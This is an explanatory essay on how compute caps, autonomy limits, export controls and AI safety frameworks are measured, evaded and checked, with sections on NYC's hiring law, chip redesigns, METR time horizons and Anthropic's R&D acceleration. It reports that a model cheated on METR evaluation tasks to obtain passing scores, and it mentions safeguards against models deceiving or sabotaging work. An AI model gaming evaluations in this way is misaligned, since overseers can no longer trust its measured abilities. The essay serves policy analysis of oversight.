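California's SB 53 forbids the largest developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow the safety frameworks they must publish. Within weeks of the law taking effect in January 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it.

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had decided to treat the model as having "High" cybersecurity capability under that framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework then called for safeguards against the model itself acting deceptively or sabotaging work. OpenAI replied, Fortune reported, that the framework required those safeguards only when high cyber capability was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work towards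 a goal for a long time without help. It said that the model had not shown such autonomy in the tests it used as proxies, that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it was confident it had complied. No public ruling on the complaint is known.

The dispute was about the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI wrote and the tests it chose for long-range autonomy, which it had no definitive way to measure. An autonomy cap written in the same way would give a developer the same room to argue that the limit did not apply. But the Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI had published both the framework and its reasons for leaving out the safeguards.

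In his newsletter, thezvi, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says Anthropic has shown that it will submit one document for the law and another "for real". He means the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote for SB 53, and its older Responsible Scaling Policy.

Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic has two documents, and Anthropic has been open about it. In December 2025 it announced that the first would be its compliance framework under SB 53, while the second would remain a voluntary policy that might go beyond the law or differ from it. Both cover much of the same ground, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems that escape control. They differ mainly in legal force, since California can penalise a company for misleading statements about its statutory framework, while Anthropic can rewrite the voluntary policy whenever it likes. Mowshowitz also charges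 that the legal document is for show. To support this, he would need an example of Anthropic doing something its compliance framework rules out, and he doesn't give one where he makes the charge. His broader worry, that any company could write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals little, doesn't depend on Anthropic having done so.

### New York City's hiring law

The best measurements of compliance with an AI law come from New York City, where Local Law 144 has applied to employers since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

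For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these documents on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Any of the 95% of employers with no posted audit may therefore have no such tool, have one it considers exempt, or be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell these cases apart.

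A state audit suggests that the city did not check compliance thoroughly. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The city had also received only two complaints about such tools in two years, which isn't surprising, since applicants seldom know that software has ranked them.

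The New York law requires audits but sets no caps, and its fines are trivial compared with those in the EU Act, so its compliance rate is weak evidence of what a frontier developer would do. Its problem of scope is more relevant. If an autonomy rule applied only to systems acting "with little human involvement", a company could exempt itself by interpreting "little" for itself, as employers in New York can with "substantially assist". Compute thresholds leave less room for interpretation, because anyone with the logs can calculate whether a training run exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

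### Chips designed to fit the limit

US export limits apply to the companies that sell chips, and they affect AI developers by making chips scarce. In October 2022 the Commerce Department required a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded two limits at once. The first was a processing performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs per second by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit values, so it scores 15,824. The second limit was 600 gigabytes per second for the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips.

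| Nvidia chip | Processing performance | Link speed (GB/s) | Position under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed from 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed until the 2023 revision |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Licence needed from 2022 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | Allowed until the 2023 revision |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Allowed until April 2025, then licensed |
| H200 | 15,824 | 900 | Licences available since January 2026 |

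Nvidia was selling a replacement for the A100 in China within weeks of the export limits. The replacement, the A800, did arithmetic just as fast, but its links to other chips were slower, at 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed in 2023, matching the H100's arithmetic speed but again with slower links. The slower links did hamper Chinese developers somewhat, because a large training run needs thousands of chips to exchange results constantly. But they didn't reduce raw operations per second, which is what a compute cap would count. Nvidia had redesigned the product around the rule, as Japanese carmakers did when they made cars heavier to qualify for an easier fuel target.

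The department closed this route in October 2023 by dropping the link-speed test. Any chip scoring 4,800 or more now needed a licence, as did many scoring 2,400 or more. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, 1.3% below the lower limit. Three chips are too few for a bunching study, but Nvidia sold all three specifically for the Chinese market, which leaves little doubt that it meant to avoid the licence requirement.

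This time the limit forced a large, real reduction in computing speed. An H20 performs about 15% as many operations per second as an H100, so the 30-day run on 10,000 H100s would need about 67,000 H20s. But the H20's memory was faster than the H100's, and memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed for inference, when a trained model generates text. Chinese developers therefore had a chip that was poor for training but good for inference, just as reasoning models were making inference more valuable. The US government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and agreed in July to grant them.

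### H200 sales in late 2026

President Trump went further in December 2025 and agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which does arithmetic as fast as an H100 and has more memory. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the rule that followed in January limited shipments to China and Macau to half the quantity sold to US customers for domestic use. It also required the chips to pass through the United States for independent testing, and the government would collect a 25% tariff on them there.

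These terms make the H200 policy a quota. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 chips from Nvidia and AMD, about a quarter of the 3.4 million the two companies had asked to sell. Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reports that each approved customer could buy up to 75,000, though the licensing records list 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries. The quota was generous as a limit on training. At 40% utilisation, a single customer with 75,000 H200s could perform 10^26 operations, ten times the figure in press accounts of the superintelligence bill, in about 39 days.

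The Chinese government, which wants its companies to buy Chinese processors, was the tighter constraint. No approved chip had shipped by May. Financial Express, citing Reuters, later reported that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while some 600,000 more waited in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University told TechCrunch that China had largely refused deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

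Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of the H200 and related licensed products to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Spread over the estimated 600,000 chips, this would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of the price. Either Nvidia hadn't yet counted most of the waiting chips as sales or the estimate is too high. On 17 November the company said it was no longer shipping these products to China. It gave no reason, and Lau and colleagues describe growing pressure in Congress for tighter limits at the time.

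### Renting and smuggling

A developer that can't buy chips can rent them, and for years it was unclear whether US law forbade this. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department had advised that selling computing power as a service was not an export, because nothing was shipped to the customer. Chinese companies therefore used restricted chips in other countries' data centres. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as sales to China fell.

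This substitution was open, and it seems to have been large. When the department acted against it in November 2026, the investment bank Jefferies estimated that the new rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Even the lower figure is more than four times the annual rate of Nvidia's licensed sales to China that autumn, though the estimate may include some chips that suppliers would have smuggled onward. Nvidia expected no loss of revenue, because other customers were waiting for the chips.

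National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that under the new rule, suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will give a company based in China or another listed country access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. Linked data centres count together towards this limit, which is equal to about 750 H100s. That many chips would take nearly 13 months to perform 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation, so the limit is far stricter than the H200 quota. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, so there is no evidence yet of how anyone has responded.

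The department also maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023. Many of the companies involved would probably not have expected this, given the earlier advice. A study counting violations of the chip limits would get very different totals before and after this announcement, even though no one's conduct had changed.

An earlier US rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, came closer to capping whole countries' compute. It would have given most countries a default allocation of 790 million units of processing performance each, or about 50,000 H100 chips, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). The Trump administration never enforced it, and the November rule formally repeals it.

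Smuggling is the hardest route to measure. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They based this on news reports, sellers' claims and trade data, and the wide range reflects how uncertain the estimate is. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's restricted processors had reached China in three months. At roughly $30,000 per chip, that is about 33,000 chips, or 130,000 a year at the same rate, which is close to the median estimate, though the two figures are for different years.

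Even the low estimate matters for a cap, because 10,000 H100s, the cluster size in the first section's example, could perform 10^25 operations in 29 days if one developer had them all. Smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers, so they may have supported few runs of that size. Some also end up in data centres abroad that serve Chinese customers, where it is hard to tell smuggling from renting. Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, was also a large provider of remote computing. The Commerce Department put it on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026.

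### What Chinese developers did with less

DeepSeek's record is the best evidence on how a developer responds to scarce chips, because the company publishes so much. It trained DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The model has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or a third of what a 10^25 FLOP cap would have allowed. Meta's largest Llama 3 model took more than eleven times as much compute, yet DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat it on most of the tests DeepSeek reported.

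Some of DeepSeek's efficiency was clearly a response to the export limits. Its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage traffic between chips, and they restricted how many machines each token's data could travel to. Engineers with the H100's faster links would have had less reason to do either. Other savings came from methods that would have been useful on any chip. Dario Amodei, whose company supports tighter export limits, argued in January 2025 that the cost of DeepSeek's model was roughly in line with the existing trend in efficiency.

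There is also evidence that chip export limits have reduced the compute Chinese developers use. Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that the training compute of the largest Chinese language models had grown about 3× a year since late 2021, compared with about 5× elsewhere. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. Although a company has little to gain by admitting a weakness in a paper that advertises its product, DeepSeek wrote in its late 2025 paper on DeepSeek-V3.2 that the model knew less about the world than the leading American models because it had been trained with less compute.

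### Two readings of the chip limits

Supporters of the limits can point out that Chinese developers trained with less compute than they wanted, said so, and remained behind. The workarounds also add expense and delay, since smuggled chips carry a markup and no warranty, and a foreign data center can cut off a customer who rents its chips. On this reading, the limits worked better each time the government closed a gap, and they would have worked better still if Chinese developers had not been able to buy the A800 and H800 or spend years openly renting chips abroad.

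Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. Critics can argue that this lag is a small result for a policy that Washington tightened repeatedly and that helped destroy Nvidia's business in China, where the company once held about 95% of the market for advanced chips. The limits also gave Chinese companies a reason to build their own processors. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that concern about this was one of Washington's reasons for allowing H200 sales. Beijing's refusal of those chips a year later suggests that the concern came too late.

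Both readings can be right, because the first is mostly about compute and the second about ability. The limits seem to have slowed the growth of training compute in China, while better methods, distillation and rented chips made up for much of the lost ability. How much is uncertain, because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been without the limits. The slower growth that Epoch found began in late 2021, a year before the first rule, so something else must explain part of it. The first rule was also fairly loose. Chinese developers could buy H800s until October 2023 and had time to stockpile them, so 2024 was arguably the first year of real scarcity. By 2026 the Chinese government was turning away chips that the US government had approved, so any shortage since then is partly due to China's own policy.

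A domestic compute cap would be more restrictive than the chip limits in some ways and less in others. Chinese developers broke no law of their own country by using restricted chips, and their government had no wish to help American inspectors. A US developer under a US cap would face subpoenas, audits and employees who could report it, so smuggling on this scale seems less likely. But the export limits reduced the supply of chips for every use, whereas a limit on training runs alone would let developers buy as many chips as they could afford and use them for inference and experiments. DeepSeek could also learn from stronger rivals abroad and, according to OpenAI, distill their models. It would have no such rivals if every developer obeyed the same cap.

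### What checking a training run would take

The existing thresholds rely on developers to report their compute honestly. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU Act, the revoked US executive order and Britain's voluntary testing all lack an independent technical way to check a reported compute figure or detect an omitted run. Erben and colleagues treat these as separate problems because checking a reported figure requires different evidence from detecting an unreported run.

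An inspector could check a declared training run by comparing the compute estimated from chip-hours with the compute estimated from the model's size and data. DeepSeek, for example, reported 2.66 million H800-hours for the main training run of DeepSeek-V3. At a peak of 10^15 operations per second, the chips could have performed 9.6 × 10^24 operations in that time. The model's size and data imply 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about 34% utilisation, which is a little below Meta's reported range and quite believable.

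The check is looser than it appears, however, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. The chip's peak speed is twice as high at that precision, and against that peak the utilisation would be only 17%. An inspector who would accept anything between 17% and 34% would also accept a hardware count that was off by a factor of two. The developer also supplies both figures being compared, so it could falsify them consistently. Erben and colleagues still recommend requiring both, and suggest that cloud companies could supply a third, since they already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. No outside company keeps such records for developers that own their data centres.

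Undeclared training runs are harder to catch. Erben and colleagues suggest making cloud companies identify their large customers, keeping a register of big clusters and their owners, protecting whistleblowers, and investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. The performance test needs no access to the developer, but DeepSeek-V3 would have failed it, because its scores were typical of models trained with ten times the compute. An unusual score may mean hidden compute or a better method, so a regulator that investigated every such score would mostly investigate developers with the best engineers.

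Scher and Thiergart propose a system closer to financial accounting. A data centre would keep a register of everything its chips did, and inspectors would verify samples by rerunning the work on a computer that both sides trusted. The owner would then have to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remained for a forbidden run. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 6.9 million H100-hours. A developer with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year, so it would have to account for more than 99% of them to rule out a single such run.

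Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use, and counts billing records and coarse power monitoring as ready. In one set of tests, software identified AI training from signals such as power and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but nobody had systematically tried to fool it. Power readings alone aren't enough to distinguish a training run from a weather simulation, and Ansari found no published study of their false-alarm rate. A 10,000-chip cluster drawing 14 megawatts is easy to notice, but at a company that also serves millions of users, power demand would be high whether or not the chips were training anything.

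A tamper-resistant counter on the chip would be the most direct way to answer the question. H100s already count their own operations, but Nvidia built those counters for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely enough to be useful. The total is at least five and a half years, longer than the 3.3-year delay from a cap in the earlier example, which assumed that methods improve 3× a year. Retrofitting existing chips with a device could be quicker. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras at once if developers or their governments gave them physical access.

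## Limits on autonomy in vehicles, human-approval rules and AI agents

Inspectors can count chips and read a data centre's electricity meter, but they have no similar way to measure how much an AI system does without a person. Car regulators have faced a version of this problem for over a decade, because the rules for a car depend on how much of the driving it does by itself.

### Levels of driving automation

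SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road at all times |
| 3 | Drives in set conditions | May look away, but must take over when asked |
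| 4 | Drives in set conditions and can stop safely without help | Need not take over in those conditions |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

The legal line usually falls between Levels 2 and 3, where the job of watching the road passes from the person to the car. SAE's standard calls the levels "assigned, rather than measured", because a level depends on the role the manufacturer designed the feature to play, not on how well it drives. A system that needs a watchful driver is therefore Level 2 however good it is, and even a crude system is Level 3 if it lets the driver look away in a traffic jam.

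UN Regulation 157 is the closest existing rule to an autonomy cap. From January 2021 it let participating countries approve Level 3 cars, but only for speeds up to 60 kilometres per hour, and only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate oncoming traffic. An amendment raised the speed limit to 130 kilometres per hour in January 2023. The higher limit requires sensors that work over a much longer distance, because a car braking at 5 metres per second squared needs about 130 metres to stop from 130 kilometres per hour, compared with about 28 metres from 60.

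Carmakers have to comply with this cap in practice, because an approval authority tests the design before sale and the feature doesn't operate above the permitted speed. But they made little use of the higher limit. Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system at 60 km/h in 2021, and didn't approve a 95 km/h version until the end of 2024. In January 2026 the newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes would leave the system out of its revised S-Class for the time being, because demand was low and the equipment expensive. The company was concentrating on a Level 2 system, which can steer at motorway speeds because the driver stays responsible. The cap therefore did little to limit how much of the steering and braking the car did, although it limited how often drivers could look away.

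### How Tesla stayed at Level 2

California's reporting duties apply only to cars at Level 3 and above. A company that tests such cars on public roads needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and must report collisions within ten days. It has also had to file a yearly count of disengagements, which are times when the test driver took over or the system gave up control. In 2025 the DMV proposed replacing that count with data on system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking, but Level 2 cars would still be exempt.

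Tesla's Full Self-Driving system steers through city streets, makes turns and stops at traffic lights. In letters to the DMV in 2020, Tesla classified it as Level 2 because the driver must supervise at all times, and said it expected the public release to stay at that level. Customers have since driven billions of miles with the system, by Tesla's count, but none of their interventions appear in California's disengagement reports.

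The DMV accepted the classification at first. In January 2022 it told Tesla that it was reconsidering, after videos showed cars driving dangerously with the system on, but it isn't known to have changed it. It pursued Tesla over its advertising instead. An administrative judge found in late 2025 that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" had misled buyers, and the DMV threatened a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state. Tesla replied that no customer had complained. In February 2026 the DMV dropped the threat because Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, but Tesla still asked a court to overturn the finding. The product's name had changed, but its classification had not, and the reports were still missing.

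Tesla is probably right that its system is Level 2 under SAE's definitions. There is no proof that it chose Level 2 to avoid reporting, since that level also leaves drivers responsible for most crashes and means the company doesn't have to prove that its cars can drive alone. For the regulator, though, the effect is much the same as reclassification. Tesla's ride services show how little the level depends on the software. In the San Francisco area, a person supervises from the driver's seat, while in Austin, Texas, Tesla has carried passengers in similar cars with nobody in that seat since June 2025.

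As a partial remedy, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has since 2021 required reports of certain crashes involving Level 2 systems as well as higher-level ones. In October 2025 it opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that cars using Tesla's driver-assistance system had run red lights and broken other traffic laws. Manufacturers still file the crash reports themselves, however, and in August 2025 the agency began asking why Tesla had filed many of them late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

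A developer could make Tesla's argument about an AI agent that works alone all afternoon, calling it an assistant because an employee nominally supervises it.

### Rules that require a person's approval

Approval rules try to ensure meaningful supervision by requiring a person to make a decision. Ben Green examined 41 government policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He found little evidence that people can provide the oversight these policies require. They tend to defer to an algorithm when it is wrong, and when they overrule it, they often make the decision less accurate or add their own biases. Green also objects that an oversight rule can make a bad system look acceptable and shift the blame for its failures onto the people assigned to oversee it.

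A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 fits both objections. An Uber test car hit and killed a woman crossing the road, and federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for not supervising its test drivers properly. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors did not charge Uber.

Green would require an organisation to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the job and that people can actually oversee it in the way proposed. For AI agents, a regulator could ask a company to mix harmless but faulty steps into the reviewers' queue and count how many they catch. That count would be much better evidence of effective oversight than a complete approval log.

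Users of AI agents already give up step-by-step approval when nobody requires it. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, reports data on the company's coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, and Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the data come from Anthropic's own logs, people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, and a count of interruptions doesn't show whether users stopped the mistakes that mattered.

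Automatic approval is appealing because approving each step by hand is slow. If an agent takes 1,000 steps in a day and a person spends 15 seconds on each, approving them takes more than four hours. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, so a strict approval rule would add work where people have the least time.

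A rule requiring approval only for irreversible actions might work better. Anthropic's study estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its developer service looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the same share applied to the 1,000 steps, a reviewer could spend ten minutes on each of the eight irreversible ones and finish in 80 minutes. But somebody has to decide which steps are irreversible. Claude did that in the study, and a company that found the rule inconvenient would have a reason to classify few steps as irreversible.

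### The time horizon

A cap on an AI system's ability would apply however closely anyone supervised the system, but only if someone could measure that ability. The best-known measure is the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR built it. The researchers combined three sets of tasks, ranging from small pieces of software work that take seconds to research problems on which experts can make progress for eight hours, and rated each task by how long it takes a human expert. They then fitted a curve to a model's successes and failures to find its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

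The effect of a cap on a model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate used to measure it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. A four-hour legal limit would ban the model if the law used the 50% rate, but the model would be far below the limit at 80%. Neither rate is obviously right. An attacker who can try many times may accept 50%, while a company that lets an agent handle payments needs close to 100%.

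Cheating is a harder problem. In June 2026, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some of its tasks, getting a passing score in ways the task didn't allow. The model's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't regard any of these figures as robust. Under a 40-hour cap, GPT-5.6 Sol would be legal only if the cheating attempts were counted as failures.

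Treating cheating as failure, the strictest-sounding method, would make a cap easier to meet for developers whose models cheat more often, because it lowers those models' measured horizons. A regulator would need a separate rule on cheating, and probably a separate penalty.

Models have also become too capable for the tasks to measure reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, which made it difficult to put an upper bound on its ability. Understanding AI points out that all the tasks are well defined and easy to check, unlike much of what people do at work. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so nobody could use those tasks to enforce a 40-hour cap. Developers' own tests have the same problem. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's autonomy evaluations are "fully saturated" and that the company now relies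 on impressions.

The time horizon is easier for outsiders to check than most measures, because METR runs the tests itself and takes no payment. But METR depends on developers for access to unreleased models. For its September test of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, which METR then approved. METR said the work wasn't meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

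### An index of AI-led research

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of the work of building AI is done by AI, which is what the superintelligence bill's sponsors worry about most. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

Anthropic acknowledges that its own models make the ratings. This could distort the trend even if nobody meant it to. Suppose Claude leads 10% of tasks and the rating model identifies all of them, but also wrongly counts 5% of the rest as led by Claude. The index would then be 14.5%. If a newer rating model wrongly counted 10% of the rest, the index would rise to 19% although the work hadn't changed. People could recheck a random sample of the ratings, much as engineers repeated auditors' readings in Gujarat, but they would need access to confidential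 research. Anthropic (2026) also relied on Claude for its *Economic Index*, asking it about anonymised transcripts to measure how much autonomy users gave it.

A legal cap on the index would also be easy to satisfy on paper. A company near a 30% limit could have a scientist approve each project's research plan, so that a person formally led the project, and change nothing else.

The index may also be measuring the wrong thing. When METR examined Anthropic's research this autumn, Anthropic staff said that AI was speeding up the work mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions mattered less. A ban on AI-led research could therefore miss most of the current speed-up. Such a ban might matter more later, since METR also saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon grow.

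### Perplexity

OpenAI proposed a different measure in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity (how well a model predicts text) and agree on limits that nobody would cross until they had better ways to monitor AI.

A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the text has N tokens, then

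log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (sum of ln p over all N tokens)

A perfect predictor would score zero, so lower scores are better and a limit would set a minimum score. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the company's scores on held-out text from its internal codebase. The middle column converts them into the average probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave the right token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

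| Log-perplexity | Average probability for the right token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

Perplexity has an advantage over training compute as the basis for a cap. When better methods or data produce a better model from the same number of operations, the perplexity score improves but the compute figure stays the same. A perplexity limit therefore wouldn't weaken as methods improved, at least for progress that improves prediction. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's scores improved much faster in 2026, which the company attributes mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only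 partly to automation.

But Pachocki concedes that reasoning at length before answering makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. Developers could therefore still add ability after training, as they could under a compute cap. Pachocki also notes that developers use different data and test sets, that perplexity has no direct link to particular tasks, and that nobody knows the lowest achievable score. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind say a low score doesn't prove a model accurate, and that Microsoft's head of AI says different laboratories' scores aren't directly comparable.

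The comparison problem is serious even if everyone uses the same test text, because developers divide text into tokens differently. A model that splits the text into 10% more tokens spreads the same total prediction error over more of them, so an average error of 0.76 per token becomes 0.69. That would move the model into the range where OpenAI expects new capabilities, even though it predicts no better. A developer trying to stay above a floor could raise its score by using fewer, longer tokens. Measuring the error per character would fix this, but it wouldn't stop a developer from leaving out training data that resembled the test.

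No one could have worked out from the scores where to put the limit, either. Pachocki says it wasn't obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which level, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the proposal in an essay on 30 November. According to NDTV Profit (2026), they want limits on how smart superintelligence can become relative to people that could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would concern whether people can still monitor the models. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, can't by itself show how smart a model is relative to people. Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models of the time predicted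 the next token better than humans did, though those models were not superintelligent.

Diario TI notes that the essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published scores because the test text is private code. Publishing the text would let anyone repeat the measurement, but developers could then train on it. If developers grant access, a trusted body could instead keep a secret set of new text and run every developer's model on it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure, but he prefers that the law, rather than an agreement among companies, determine who may proceed.

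### Has AI doubled the speed of research at Anthropic?

A legislature could also cap the pace of progress, for example by requiring a pause once AI had doubled the speed at which a company improves its models. Anthropic and METR both published figures close to that threshold in the autumn of 2026, and newspapers could easily present them as contradictory.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports no sign in the company's own measures that AI had lastingly doubled Anthropic's speed of development. Six weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate.

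| | Anthropic, 22 September | METR, 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Acceleration caused by AI | Acceleration from all causes |
| Condition | It must be sustained | None |
| Evidence | Internal measures at that date | Scores up to October, including newer unreleased models |
| Result | Below 2× | 1.9×, with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 2.8× |

METR's and Anthropic's figures measure different things. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Counting only 80% of the extra 0.9 gives a rate of about 1.7× attributable to AI, which is below Anthropic's threshold. The same calculation gives 1.4× and 2.4× at the ends of METR's interval, and the 80% is itself very uncertain, so METR's numbers neither confirm nor refute the September statement.

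METR also compared the public risk report that Anthropic issued in August with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In a May 2026 review of an earlier risk report, METR had found that Anthropic's evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks, based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, that the company has already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

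The 1.9× figure is uncertain because it comes from an index of test scores that favours tasks with easily checked answers, and METR says that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were 20% higher than the one METR used, the acceleration would be about 1.6×. METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, so a regulator tracking only the growth in training compute would have missed it.

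Researchers' own estimates don't settle how much AI speeds up their work. In informal polls, Anthropic staff using its best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, which METR treats as very weak evidence. In an earlier METR trial, 16 experienced programmers using early-2025 tools believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower, according to Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The tools are far better now, but the trial has become hard to repeat. In METR's February 2026 update, 30% to 50% of developers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the trial misses the tasks on which AI probably helps most.

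Outsiders can't redo METR's analysis. Its researchers saw internal scores, compute records and staff interviews over 11 weeks, but Anthropic supplied the data and could redact anything that wasn't public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check. In a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that explaining what drives the speed-up would show rivals how to go faster. That fear is reasonable and would apply equally to any public record kept under a cap. A government inspector with a duty of secrecy could see the evidence without publishing it, but the public would then have to trust the inspector.

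A separate arrangement gives METR more freedom. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that since October, six METR employees have had access to Anthropic's internal systems similar to that of the company's own risk staff. They can publish without prior approval, subject to redactions in a few defined areas such as customer data and some details of model design.

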